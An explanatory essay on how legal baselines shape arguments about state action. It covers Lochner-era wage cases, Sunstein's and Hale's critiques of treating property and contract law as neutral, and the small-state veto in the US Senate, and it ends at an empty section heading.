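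Four justices dissented. John Marshall Harlan, joined by two others, thought the legislature could reasonably believe that bakers' working conditions endangered their health, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York (1905)*. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing alone, complained that the majority had relied on "an economic theory which a large part of the country does not entertain". States already limited contracts in many ways, such as capping interest rates and banning work on Sundays. Holmes would have let majorities turn their opinions into law unless any reasonable person would agree that the law violated the country's fundamental principles. Whittington points out in *The Troublesome Case of Lochner* that only Holmes thought the Court had no business judging such laws. Harlan accepted the Court's power to veto them but wanted the Court to use it less readily.

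### From Adkins to Elsie Parrish

In 1918, Congress created a board that could set minimum wages for women and minors in the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court struck the law down by 5 votes to 3 in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital of the District of Columbia* (1923). Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that freedom of contract "is the general rule, and restraint the exception" (quoted in Balkinization, 2024). He objected that the law made employers support poor workers whose poverty they had not caused. He also worried that women could lose their jobs if the minimum wage covered only them, since an employer might hire a man instead.

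The ruling threatened every similar state law. New York tried again with a new statute, which required Joseph Tipaldo, a laundry manager in Brooklyn, to raise the pay of nine workers from $10 to $14.88 a week. He paid them the higher wage and made them hand back the difference. *New Deal Minimum Wage Cases* reports that he went to jail for forgery and conspiracy, and that in 1936 the Supreme Court ruled for him by 5 to 4, relying on *Adkins*.

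Washington State had passed its own minimum wage for women in 1913. In 1933, Elsie Parrish became a chambermaid at the Cascadian Hotel in Wenatchee, at 22½ cents an hour. She was earning 25 cents when the hotel discharged her in 1935, according to EBSCO. The legal minimum was $14.50 for a 48-hour week, and at 25 cents an hour she would have made $12. She sued for $216.19, which she calculated as the difference over her whole time at the hotel. The hotel offered her $17, as Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018) recounts, and argued that the minimum wage was unconstitutional.

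Parrish won in March 1937, by 5 votes to 4, and the Court overruled *Adkins*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution protects people from arbitrary restraint but not from reasonable regulation. He added that when workers earned too little to live on, taxpayers covered through public relief what employers did not pay. The community, he wrote, did not have to provide "a subsidy for unconscionable employers" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*).

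Nobody had amended the Constitution, and the Court had the same nine justices as in 1936. One of them, Owen Roberts, had voted against New York's law and now voted for Washington's. President Franklin Roosevelt had proposed adding justices to the Court in February 1937, and historians have long argued over whether that threat affected the ruling. The justices had heard Parrish's case two months before he announced the plan.

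### Sunstein on the choice of baseline

Many critics of *Lochner* blame the justices for overruling elected legislatures. Sunstein's article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) and his book *The Partial Constitution* (1993) identify a different mistake. *The Constitution of Reasons*, Robin West's 1994 review of the book, sets out his premises.

Sunstein agrees with the *Lochner* majority that government should be neutral, meaning that it should act for public reasons and not simply to favor one group over another. But judging whether a law favors someone requires a baseline. In his account, the justices used whatever people already had under the common law. A minimum wage therefore looked like a transfer from employers to workers, which the state had to justify, while having no minimum wage looked like leaving people alone and needed no justification.

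Sunstein replies that the common law is also law, made by judges and enforced by public officials. Without rules of property and contract there would be no labor market, so every wage already depended on the state. In the 1920s, the lawyer and economist Robert Hale had similarly argued that property law gives owners much of their power to set the terms on which others work. On this view, a state with no minimum wage has also chosen a wage policy. Sunstein reads Hughes's remark about subsidies as the moment when the Court understood this.

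Parrish's pay shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a woman in Wenatchee needed the full $14.50 a week to live on, and public relief covered whatever her wages did not.

| Baseline | With a minimum wage of $14.50 | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The wage in her contract, $12 | The hotel gives Parrish an extra $2.50 | The state has not intervened |
| The cost of living, $14.50 | The hotel pays the full cost of her labor | Taxpayers give the hotel $2.50 |

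Sunstein uses the term *status quo neutrality* for the habit behind the first row, which is to treat existing distributions as neutral and any departure from them as partisan. Robert Bennett's *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* quotes his definition, which covers existing property, income, legal rights, natural talents and even preferences. Sunstein responds that government needs a reason for what it leaves in place as well as for what it changes.

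### Joshua DeShaney and the state's failure to act

Sunstein thinks courts still make this mistake, and one of his examples is a child-abuse case. In 1980, a Wyoming court gave Randy DeShaney custody of his infant son, Joshua, and the two moved to Winnebago County, Wisconsin. Two years later, county officials received a report that DeShaney was hitting the boy. In January 1983, a hospital doctor suspected abuse, and a court placed Joshua in the hospital's custody. Three days later, a team of officials decided they had too little evidence of abuse, and the court sent him home. A caseworker visited every month and recorded suspicious injuries to Joshua's head, but did nothing more. In March 1984, DeShaney beat Joshua into a coma. The boy, who was four, suffered severe and permanent brain damage.

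Joshua and his mother sued the county, arguing that it had deprived him of liberty without due process by failing to protect him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, 6 to 3, in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do and does not guarantee anyone's safety. A state must provide medical care for prisoners because it has locked them up and they can't look after themselves. But officials had only known of the dangers to Joshua, Rehnquist wrote, and the state "played no part in their creation."

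That last claim depends on the baseline. The law had given Joshua's father custody, and a court had returned the boy to him after the hospital reported suspected abuse. A neighbor who took Joshua away could have gone to jail. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, added that Wisconsin had set up a department to handle such cases, which encouraged everyone else to rely on it. This account is more accurate than saying that the state stood by.

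But it doesn't settle who should have won. Someone can accept that the law helped put Joshua in danger and still doubt that judges should decide how much protection a state owes each child. Rehnquist pointed out that if social workers had removed the boy too soon, they might have been accused of violating his father's rights under the same clause. He left the extent of the state's duty to voters and legislatures.

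### What the justices believed

In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein (2003) rejects three historical claims in Sunstein's article: that the justices saw the common law as part of nature, that they tried to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court gave up *Lochner* because it recognized a mistake about baselines.

The Court consistently upheld workers' compensation laws, though judges who thought the common law natural would presumably have defended it against them. These laws replaced the common-law rules on workplace injuries and made employers pay whether or not they were at fault. One of them made employers pay into a state fund when a worker without heirs died on the job.

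In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernstein lists many other laws that the Court allowed. It never interfered with inheritance taxes or widows' pensions. It let states require mining companies and railroads to pay workers in cash, and dictate how mines weighed the coal that determined miners' pay. In *Holden v. Hardy*, Justice Henry Brown wrote that mine owners and their workers "do not stand upon an equality," so the legislature could step in. Brown later joined the majority in *Lochner*. Bernstein says the main redistributive laws the Court struck down were those it thought served only to help unions, such as bans on firing workers for joining one.

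In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds that the Court rejected every other challenge to a maximum-hours law, before and after *Lochner*. The justices also used liberty of contract in cases that had nothing to do with wealth. In *Meyer v. Nebraska*, decided the same year as *Adkins*, they struck down a law that banned teaching young children in foreign languages. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, they struck down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools. These rulings are the best argument for the Court's veto, since they protected religious and immigrant minorities from hostile majorities.

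Hughes's 1937 opinion gives some support to Bernstein's third objection. Most of it argues that the minimum wage was a reasonable use of the police power, and Hughes introduced the point about subsidies as an additional consideration. The legal historian Barry Cushman, in *Rethinking the New Deal Court* (1998), traces the change to concessions the justices had made in earlier police-power cases. In 1934, for example, they let New York set a minimum price for milk. Once a state could regulate the price of milk, it was harder to explain why it couldn't regulate wages.

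Sunstein conceded that Bernstein had examined the Court's record "with far more care than I did" and that "Lochner's Legacy" was "not a work of legal history". But in *Lochnering*, Sunstein (2003) argued that Bernstein had not explained what the justices thought the police power was for, and that their view of it was closely connected to common-law baselines. This is a reasonable reply for minimum wages. A hotel that paid the agreed wage had done nothing wrong under contract law, so the justices had trouble seeing what harm a higher wage would correct. The reply is weaker for working hours. Sunstein still wrote that the police power, as the Court understood it, did not include the power to set maximum hours, although the Court had upheld such laws for miners and women.

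Cushman's account lies between theirs. He thinks the most important principle in these cases was neutrality, which barred laws that took from one group to give to another without a public purpose. But he warns against looking for a single idea behind scores of decisions that more than two dozen justices made over four decades. Bernstein has moved toward Cushman's view. He once explained the cases by the justices' dislike of class legislation, then by their belief in natural rights, and now allows for some of both. Some scholars think the revision has gone too far. Jedediah Purdy, in *Lochner and Liberty*, calls the traditional story "way too crude" as an account of legal doctrine, but thinks it is right about how laissez-faire ideas in the wider culture influenced the courts.

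The evidence is against Sunstein's strong historical claim. The justices did not generally oppose redistribution, and they let legislatures replace large parts of the common law. But Sutherland's opinion in *Adkins* supports a narrower claim. He stated openly that freedom of contract was the rule and that anyone who wanted to restrict it had to show why.

The conceptual claim doesn't depend on what the justices believed. A judge may know that people made contract law and still demand reasons only from those who want to change it. Cushman's principle has the same problem, since a court must decide what belonged to one group before it can say that a law takes from that group and gives to another. When Sutherland said that a minimum wage made the hotel pay for someone else's poverty, he was already assuming that the hotel owed no more than the lower wage.

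### Rejecting one baseline without choosing another

The second row of the table has a baseline too. Hughes compared the hotel's wage with the cost of living, but he could have compared it with what would have happened if Parrish had no job. Taxpayers might then have had to pay the whole $14.50 a week instead of $2.50, in which case the hotel was saving them $12. From this baseline, the hotel looks more like the source of a subsidy than the recipient. Sunstein has shown that contract law is not a neutral starting point, but it doesn't follow that the cost of living should replace it.

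Bennett raises this objection against *The Partial Constitution* as a whole. Sunstein wants reason to supply the baselines, but according to Bennett he never specifies what counts as a good enough reason. In discussing the constitutional limits on taking property, Sunstein defends existing holdings because people need stability to plan and some independence from the government. Bennett wonders how this fits with the rest of the book. He also points out that Sunstein would regulate broadcasters heavily and newspapers only mildly, which is roughly what American law already did. We might expect someone who reasoned without regard to the status quo to question that difference first.

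Another difficulty is how often officials would have to justify existing rules. If officials consider each restriction on property separately, each may seem reasonable, but the restrictions together may destroy the stability Sunstein values. If officials reconsider the whole system each time, nobody can rely on any of it.

Sunstein can answer that stability is itself a reason for keeping a rule, and one that others can weigh. The stability of contracts might justify not rewriting a wage agreement halfway through its term, but it is a poor reason for refusing to set a minimum wage for future agreements. His demand for reasons is therefore more useful than Bennett allows, though it still can't resolve a dispute in which each side has good reasons and neither persuades the other.

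### How a demand for reasons could block reform

West draws two opposing conclusions from Sunstein's premises. One is that judges should defer to legislatures that try to correct an unjust status quo, which is how Sunstein reads Parrish's case. The other is that if the common law is an act of the state, people can also challenge it under the Constitution. For example, a shopping center owner who excludes protesters relies on trespass law, and a court might find that this use of the law interferes too much with public debate. Such challenges could help reformers, but they would also give more power to judges, who might not agree with the reformers.

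Sunstein says that every law, new as well as old, must rest on public reasons, and that a majority's consent or a compromise between interest groups is not enough. The Bakeshop Act might well have failed a strict version of this test. It had a public reason, the health of bakers and their customers, but it passed unanimously partly because the union and the large bakeries both wanted to hurt their competitors. Judges who looked behind its stated purpose, as Peckham did, could have struck it down in the name of public reason instead of liberty of contract.

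Sunstein reduces this danger by addressing most of his constitutional demands to legislators and citizens. He accepts that judges should often decline to enforce even a correct principle. But when they do, existing law stays in force until a legislature changes it, even if no one has given a good reason for keeping it.

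## Robert Hale's argument that property law shapes market incomes

Robert Hale (1884–1969), whose work Sunstein used to criticize the Supreme Court, worked out step by step how property law affects wages and profits. He applied the argument to every kind of income, including wages that no statute regulated.

Hale belonged to a loose movement of the 1920s and 1930s called *legal realism*. The realists doubted that judges could deduce answers to hard cases from general ideas such as property or liberty. They thought judges were choosing policies, and they wanted lawyers to study how each rule affected people. Hale's best-known article began as a review of a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to leave most economic matters alone. Richard Epstein, who counts himself a defender of laissez-faire, admits in *The Assault that Failed* (1999) that people remember Carver's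 book only for the "drubbing" Hale gave it.

### A worker with no money

Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that property law restrains even people who use no force, whereas Carver had thought it merely stopped people from using force against the owner. Someone who quietly picks an apple in another person's orchard breaks the law without threatening anybody. In effect, the owner has a veto over what everyone else does with her apples, and she can charge for her consent.

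Hale then considered a worker who has no money and doesn't want to work for anyone. The worker has to eat, and though no law forbids eating in general, all the food in the community belongs to somebody. To grow his own, he would need land, but in a settled country all the farmland has owners too. To make things to sell, he would need machinery, and its owners usually let people use it only if they give up any claim to the product. Unless some owner is generous, he must take a job or starve. Hale concluded that the law of property "coerces people into working for factory owners".

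Owners are under pressure too. A factory earns nothing if its workers stay home or its customers keep their money, so the owner pays workers more than they need to survive. Hale also called this coercion. He described wages, rent, interest and profit as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons". He used "coercion" for any pressure that makes a person do something to avoid a worse alternative, and insisted that calling an act coercive did not condemn it.

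### One shoe factory under four sets of rules

In *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* (1943), Hale used the example of a shoe factory. Workers, lenders and suppliers all help to make the shoes, but only the factory owner ends up owning them, because the others have given up their claims in exchange for money. How much money they get depends on what each side could do without a deal. Hale gave no figures, but a simple example shows how the law affects the amount.

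Suppose a worker and the owner's machines together produce $100 worth of shoes a day, after the cost of materials. If the two can't agree, the worker can make $20 a day at odd jobs, and the owner can hire someone else and still clear $70. An agreement therefore adds only $10. If they split this gain equally, the worker gets $25 and the owner gets $75. The owner's fallback is good partly because the courts forbid strikes, so he never has to replace more than one or two people at a time.

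Now suppose the courts stop forbidding strikes. If all the workers walked out together, the owner would clear only $40 per worker while he looked for replacements. An agreement now adds $40, and the wage rises to $40. The machines, the workers' skills and the price of shoes have not changed.

| Legal rules | Worker's fallback | Owner's fallback | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts forbid strikes | $20 | $70 | $25 |
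| Workers may strike | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Workers may strike, and a tax on land pays $10 a day to anyone without a regular job | $30 | $40 | $45 |
| Workers may strike, and owners of idle farmland must rent it cheaply to anyone who asks | $40 | $40 | $50 |

None of these rules sets a wage. The wage rises most when the courts stop doing something, so it would be odd to call $25 the free-market wage and $40 the result of intervention.

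The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, in *The Stakes of Law, or Hale and Foucault!* (1991), accepts that an economist can explain the wage by the scarcity of labor, the workers' savings or their skill at bargaining, but points out that each explanation depends on the legal rules. A large strike fund, for example, is no use to public employees whom the law forbids to strike. He adds that what it means to own a factory can also change. After Congress gave workers the right to organize, judges had to decide whether union organizers could enter a plant against the owner's wishes. They ruled that organizers sometimes could, which took away part of the owner's right to keep people out. Kennedy allows that many rules may hardly affect the distribution of income between groups, including some that matter a great deal to the parties to a lawsuit.

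### Morris Cohen on property and sovereignty

Lawyers traditionally separate property, a person's power over things, from sovereignty, a ruler's power over people. The philosopher Morris Cohen questioned this division in a lecture, *Property and Sovereignty* (1927). He thought the essence of property is the right to exclude others, and that someone who can exclude people from what they need can make them serve him. In the Bible, for example, Jacob has to work for Laban because he wants to marry Laban's daughters and acquire some of his cattle. Property law also assigns goods that don't exist yet. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6 percent on its investment, it assigns part of what society will produce to that company.

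Cohen did not think this was an argument against private property. People need some form of government, and private ownership might be a good one. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, Merrill agrees that property and political sovereignty are both ways of governing, but denies that more of one simply means less of the other. Someone who wants strong property rights against strangers will also want plenty of help from the state.

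### What follows from Hale's argument

A government that declines to regulate wages is still enforcing a distribution of income. If a bill to protect strikers fails, judges keep ordering strikers to stop, and the owner keeps his $75. Kennedy makes the same point about things the law permits. In most places, a builder may put up a wall that blocks a neighbor's light and lowers the value of her house. Legislators and judges could forbid this or make the builder pay, so Kennedy says their inaction is a policy, at least in the abstract sense that the law could have produced a different outcome.

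Hale's argument doesn't imply that the distribution is unjust. Someone could accept every step of it and still think the factory owner deserves his $75 because he took the risk of building the factory.

It also does not follow that any particular change would be an improvement. The table assumes that the factory keeps producing $100 a day whatever the wage is, but a lower return might discourage people from building factories. Hale conceded that many inequalities of income encourage production in ways that help others, and that removing some of the rest could cause serious temporary disruption. He also warned that handing control of a factory to public officials or an elected union would transfer the power to constrain people from one group to another without reducing the amount of constraint.

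Readers have often drawn stronger conclusions, and Hale's vocabulary encouraged them to. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, maintains that Hale meant "coercion" as a completely neutral term, but finds it almost impossible to use the word without emotion. He adds that Hale often combined neutral claims about law with his own value judgments, and the combination made government action seem called for.

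### Is refusing to deal a form of coercion?

The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted a narrower definition of coercion. In *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (reprinted in 1981), he argued that coercion must leave its target worse off than if the other person had done nothing. An offer adds an option, so it isn't coercive, however high the price. By this test, an employer who offers $25 a day to someone making $20 at odd jobs has not coerced him.

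Hayek allowed some exceptions. If one person controls all the water in an oasis and demands extraordinary services for it, he is coercing the people who live there. The only doctor who can perform an urgent operation is also coercing his patient if he insists on unusual terms. Hayek explained that people count on such help as a right, so refusing it makes their situation worse.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard thought these exceptions ruined the theory. In Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, he points out that the owner of the spring did not cause the drought. He also argues that if a doctor coerces patients by refusing to treat them, forcing him to work would count as preventing coercion. For Rothbard, only physical force, or the threat of it, against a person or his just property is coercion. This definition is clear, but it depends on the word "just". To tell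 whether someone is using force against an owner or defending himself from one, we must already know who owns what, which is the question Hale raised.

Hayek and Hale disagreed partly because they compared the worker's situation with different alternatives. Hayek compared it with one in which the employer never made an offer, so he saw no harm done by the employer. Hale compared it with one in which the law did not bar the worker from the food, land and machines around him. An employer may therefore have coerced nobody in Hayek's sense, even though the legal system he relies on leaves the worker badly off if he refuses the job.

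Richard Epstein gives a different defense of markets in Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (2007). He defines coercion as threatening force to achieve some conscious end, and excludes refusals to deal. If rejecting an offer were coercive, he argues, no transaction would be voluntary, and even negotiating would be suspect. He treats monopolists somewhat differently, because their refusals hurt more when customers have nowhere else to go. But he thinks most labor markets are competitive, so workers can look for another employer.

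Epstein accepts that the state uses coercion to protect property and collect taxes. But he presumes in favor of liberty of action, so anyone who wants to use coercion has to justify it. In his view, a minimum wage fails this test because it relies on the threat of force against employers and prevents jobs that both sides would have agreed to and gained from. He thinks property passes because it benefits everyone in the long run. Where land is cheap, dry and fit only for grazing, landowners may all do better by letting cattle roam. Once the land has other uses, nobody will invest in it if they first need everyone's consent. Exclusive ownership removes this obstacle because only the owner can veto a use of the land.

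This is a good reason to have private property, but the presumption for liberty doesn't settle what owners should be able to do. A union organizer who walks peacefully into a factory is exercising her liberty, and so is the owner who calls the police to remove her. Epstein has to decide between them by asking which rule works better, which is the same question Hale wanted people to ask about wages.

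### If coercion is everywhere

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks Hale won his argument with Carver only by using too broad an idea of coercion. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a summary of his article of the same name in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, he applies Hale's reasoning to the human body. The law forbids a dying patient to take someone else's kidney without permission. By Hale's logic, a person who refuses to donate one is coercing the patient. If coercion is everywhere, Zwolinski argues, pointing it out can't show which arrangements deserve criticism.

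Hale could accept the kidney example, because he never claimed that coercion was always wrong. People can recognize that the law backs a person's right to her own kidneys and still think the right fully justified. The example is a better reply to people who cite Hale to argue that capitalism is unjust because it is coercive. They need another premise to explain why property is objectionable when control over one's own body is not.

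Zwolinski sees a problem with the libertarian definition of coercion. If voluntary exchange is never coercive, then a monopoly is no more coercive than a competitive market, and libertarians can't use coercion to explain why competition is better. He proposes instead to call all state-backed limits on people's options coercive and then ask how much each one matters. A limit matters less when people have good alternatives, when it doesn't threaten their vital interests and when power is widely spread. A company town does badly by these standards, and a competitive market with a decent safety net usually does well. In the shoe factory, this means looking at what the worker would earn without the job. Someone who would make $40 a day can refuse a bad offer more easily than someone who would make $20.

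### Hume and the value of stable possession

David Hume gave a reason to respect existing property that doesn't depend on a definition of coercion. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that people need settled rules about who has what, because goods are scarce and easy to take. He thought the most natural first rule was that everyone keeps what they already have. Such a rule lets people plan, trade and live together without constantly fighting over goods, even if the original distribution was arbitrary.

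Cohen accepted much of this. Even if a family's remote ancestor got its land by robbery in the days of William the Conqueror, taking the land now from people who have held it in good faith would make everyone else's property less secure. Cohen concluded that any existing form of property has a claim to continue until someone shows that changing it is worth the effort.

This is a stronger defense of the status quo than saying that existing property is natural or that the state plays no part in it, because it openly treats old and new rules differently and offers a reason. But that reason applies to any rules people have grown used to, including those that limit property. Where workers have long been free to strike, it counts against a new ban. The argument also has limits when people are desperate: Hayek cites Hume's view that the reasons for respecting property lapse in a besieged city where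 there isn't enough to go around.

### What remains of the difference between acting and not acting

In 1943, Hale described how many judges had used the distinction between acting and not acting in ways that favored employers. They held that failing to work was not an act but that joining with others to stop work was, so strikers had to show that their purpose justified the harm. A company that dismissed people to put pressure on them needed no justification in many courts, because it had merely stopped employing them. Its officers had also acted together, but the law treated the company as a single person.

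Hale's argument makes it hard to excuse a distribution by saying that the government did nothing. Keeping a rule still differs from changing it, because people have made plans around the old one. If the law abolishes a right to collect income, someone who paid the full market price for that right loses money she spent in good faith. Hale thought she had a better claim to sympathy than someone who got the right for nothing.

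Hale doubted that people's reliance on existing property rights justifies protecting property as broadly as is often supposed. The law lets competitors, falling demand and new regulations destroy the value of an investment. It gave no protection to a worker who had spent years learning a trade and then lost his job, though he might suffer as much as an investor. Protecting one person's expectations can also defeat another's, as when a higher railroad rate supports the value of the railroad's shares at the expense of farmers who ship grain.

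Predictability is a related reason for caution about changing the law. Hayek thought state coercion did the least harm when it followed general rules that people knew in advance and that applied equally to everyone. This counts against sudden or selective changes, but not against a general right to strike that a legislature announces a year ahead.

Changing a rule also causes losses, even when the new rule is better. Hale criticized Carver for looking only at the long run and ignoring the bankruptcies and unemployment that might come first. A legislature can often reduce such losses by phasing in a reform or compensating the people who lose most. Cohen thought compensation was usually wise when the state takes property, because it preserves a general feeling of security, though he denied that justice always requires it.

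How much weight reliance deserves depends on the reform. Reliance is a serious objection to canceling a right that someone bought last year. Hale thought it did not apply to taxes on inheritances or on future increases in land value, because these prevent new inequalities and leave existing holdings alone. A veto can block a reform equally well whether or not anyone has relied on the old rule.

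## The US Senate and the blocking power of small states

Every American state elects two senators, whatever its population, and no bill becomes federal law without the Senate's approval. Senators from states with small populations can therefore block bills that senators representing most Americans support. The small states won this power in 1787, when the large states needed their consent to form a stronger union. The main beneficiaries of equal votes have since changed, from slaveholders in the decades before the Civil War to the Republican Party since the late 1960s.

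### The bargain of 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, each state had one vote in Congress, and any amendment required all thirteen to agree. Equal voting was therefore already the rule when delegates met in Philadelphia that summer, and it would remain so if they failed to replace the Articles. Delaware's assembly had forbidden its delegates to give up the equal vote, according to a document collection from Utah Valley University.

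Delegates from the large states wanted seats in both houses to depend on population. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the compromise, they argued that their states contributed more to the nation's finances and defense. James Madison's notes, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Saturday, June 30*, record James Wilson of Pennsylvania calculating that if every state had an equal vote, seven states holding 24 of every 90 Americans could outvote six states holding the other 66. Alexander Hamilton called the dispute "a contest for power, not for liberty", and asked whether people in small states would be any less free than people in large ones.

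Gunning Bedford of Delaware threatened in reply that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith" (quoted by Concordia University Irvine). Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut offered a compromise: House seats would be allocated by population, and states would have equal votes in the Senate. He defended it by calling the country "partly national; partly federal" (National Park Service, *Friday, June 29, 1787*).

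Rufus King of Massachusetts preferred doing nothing to giving every state an equal vote, according to the National Park Service's *Saturday, July 14, 1787*. Luther Martin of Maryland also disliked the compromise, but preferred trying it to doing nothing. Two days later the convention adopted it by one vote. The delegates voted by state, so Delaware had as much say as Virginia.

In *American Democracy* (2004), a review of a book by the political scientist Robert Dahl, the law professor Miranda McGowan calls this a classic hold-out. The delegates all considered the Articles unworkable, she explains, and needed most of the states to ratify a replacement. The small states obtained equal votes as "rent" for their consent. No single state could have demanded this alone, because the new Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it. That threshold broke the Articles' rule of unanimity,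 as George Scialabba notes in The American Prospect. The framers ignored the veto that rule gave each state, but they wrote another into the Constitution, which forbids depriving a state of its equal vote without its consent. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson has attacked this provision.

### How few people can block a bill

In 1790, the largest state, Virginia, had about 14 times as many people as the smallest, Delaware. Virginia had 821,287, counting the areas that became Kentucky and West Virginia, and Delaware had 59,096 (Evans, 2024, *Senate Countermajoritarianism*). In the 2020 census, California had 39.5 million people and Wyoming had 577,000, a ratio of more than 68 to 1. Census Bureau estimates for 2024 put the ratio at about 67 to 1.

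Senators can also *filibuster*, which means blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end. Since 1975, ending debate on most bills has required the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support.

The 41 senators needed to sustain a filibuster could represent as little as about 11 percent of the population of the fifty states. On the 2020 figures, the twenty least populous states have 33.9 million people and 40 senators, and Utah, the next smallest, supplies the forty-first. If each senator represents half of a state's people, the 41 represent 35.5 million. Defeating a bill outright takes 51 votes, which the 25 smallest states and one senator from Louisiana could provide. Together they represent about 17 percent of the population. In 1790, the smallest possible Senate majority represented 27 percent, almost exactly Wilson's 24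 in 90.

Such a coalition is unlikely to form, because small-state senators disagree with each other. Those from Vermont, Rhode Island and Hawaii usually vote against those from Wyoming and Idaho. Senators mostly filibuster with their party. Counted the same way, the 41 Republicans from the least populous states in the Senate that convened in 2025 represented about 19 percent of the population. A whole party usually represents far more, as in 2021–22, when the fifty Republican senators represented about 44 percent.

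The extra votes give small states an advantage even when they don't vote together, because any of them may supply the vote a bill needs. In *The Senate* (1997), Baker and Dinkin calculated how likely each state was to cast the deciding vote in Congress as a whole, assuming each state's members voted together. California had about 30 times as many people as Rhode Island but was only 7.4 times as likely to be decisive. They argue that equal Senate votes move federal money toward small states. Equal votes also make it hard for large states to block national laws that suit everyone else, so they strengthen some minorities' vetoes and weaken others'.

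### How slaveholders came to need the Senate

The small-state delegates of 1787 demanded equal votes in the Senate for reasons other than protecting slavery. A defense of the Senate in the Washington Examiner argues that seats based on population would have helped slaveholders more, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population in distributing House seats. This was plausible in the early years. *Countermajoritarianism in the Antebellum Senate* (Evans and Hoffman 2023) counts seven free states and six slave states among the original thirteen, which gave the North a slight edge in the Senate. Southerners looked to the House for protection because Virginia and North Carolina were among the most populous states.

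As the North grew faster than the South, the House became more hostile to the spread of slavery. Southern politicians relied on the Senate to block the House, and they kept their share of Senate seats by pairing new slave states with new free ones. Mississippi entered with Indiana, Alabama with Illinois, and Missouri with Maine. Evans and Hoffman studied Senate votes in which the winning side represented fewer people than the losing side. Between 1845 and 1853, the five states that won such votes most often were all southern.

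The Examiner's argument therefore explains the founding better than it explains the decades that followed. As the population changed, the same rule that had protected Delaware came to protect slaveowners in much larger states.

### Why protect this minority?

Dahl made the best-known case against giving states equal votes in the Senate in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001). He argued that citizens' votes should count equally because one person's good matters as much as another's. The Senate gives a voter in Wyoming far more weight than one in California. Dahl compared the United States with 21 other countries that had been democracies since at least 1950 and found that the United States had the most unequal representation, standing out even among federal systems such as Germany and Australia.

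The comparison shows that a federal democracy can be stable without this much inequality, but not that the inequality makes government work badly. McGowan points out that Dahl could not link particular constitutions to greater stability or stronger protection of free speech, because all the countries were stable and their histories differed so much. Dahl's objection rests mainly on political equality.

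Dahl accepted that a democracy may sometimes protect a minority from the majority, but he asked what interest the protection served. Residents of Delaware and Rhode Island share little besides living in small states, and he saw no sign that they had ever needed protection from Congress. The law professor Richard Primus (2018) argues in *More on the Unprincipled Nature of the Senate* that the only interest small states share is in keeping their extra power. If people whose surnames began with Q or X had extra seats, they would share that interest too, but nobody would think it justified the seats.

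*The US Senate* (2013), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, describes a teacher who asks students to imagine a Senate with two votes for each racial or ethnic group in the census. Almost all call the idea undemocratic. When the teacher replies that the real Senate already counts votes unequally, they say that small states need protection. They have to explain why people in Wyoming need it more than groups that have suffered centuries of discrimination. A review in The American Prospect of Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer's book *Sizing Up the Senate* says that equal state votes protect small-state residents at the expense of Black and Hispanic Americans.

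Dahl went further and claimed that the Senate "has sometimes served to protect the interests of the most privileged minorities" (quoted in Gamwell (2002), in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?*). Slaveholders are the clearest example. In *The Undemocratic Elements of the Constitution*, an excerpt from the book, Dahl adds that it took nearly two centuries to overcome "the effective veto of a minority of states" on protecting Black Americans' right to vote. Equal state votes were not the only cause of that delay. Southern senators also used the filibuster against civil-rights bills, which they could have done even if seats had been based on population.

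Like Przeworski, who thought the usual checks on majorities were too broad, Dahl preferred narrower protections. A constitution can bar any majority from restricting freedom of religion, or require more than a simple majority on a few subjects that matter especially to a minority.

### When the losing side represents more people

Because state populations differ, a majority of senators can represent a minority of the population. To measure how often this happens, the political scientist C. Lawrence Evans examined every recorded Senate vote from 1789 to 2022. He credited each senator with half of the state's population and added up the people represented on each side. He called a vote *countermajoritarian* if the side with more senators represented fewer people, or if the vote was tied and the losing yes side represented more.

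About 12 percent of all votes met this definition. The share ranged from 2 percent in 2013–14, under a Democratic majority, to almost 40 percent in 2017–18, under a Republican one. It rose when votes were close and when the majority party represented a smaller part of the country. Changes in how unevenly the population was spread across the states had no clear independent effect. Small states' extra votes matter most when one party holds most of those states and the other holds the large ones.

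Before the late 1960s, countermajoritarian votes were less common, and Democrats were somewhat more often on the winning side. Republicans have been the main winners since then, by a wide margin since the mid-1990s. Evans cites a study by Richard Johnson and Lisa Miller that reached a similar result by another method. They recalculated more than 800 important votes from 1961 to 2019, giving large states more weight, and found that over 17 percent would have gone the other way, mostly to the Democrats' benefit.

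Senators who together represent a minority of the population rarely win the vote on whether to pass a bill. From 1945 to 2022, they won only 3 percent of votes on whole measures, compared with 13 percent of votes on amendments. The Republican tax cuts of 2017 were an exception. Most bills that reach a final vote already have broad support, so Evans concludes that unequal representation mainly affects what the Senate blocks or weakens before that point. In 2022, for example, a bill to protect access to abortion failed by 49 to 51, although the senators who voted for it represented more people than those who voted against it.

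Evans's method has limits. It treats everyone in a state as if they agreed with their senators, so millions of Republicans in California count toward the Democratic side. It also can't count the bills that party leaders never brought to a vote because they expected to lose. And a different Senate would have had different members and voted on different bills, so the actual votes don't show what it would have passed.

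### When the filibuster helps the larger population

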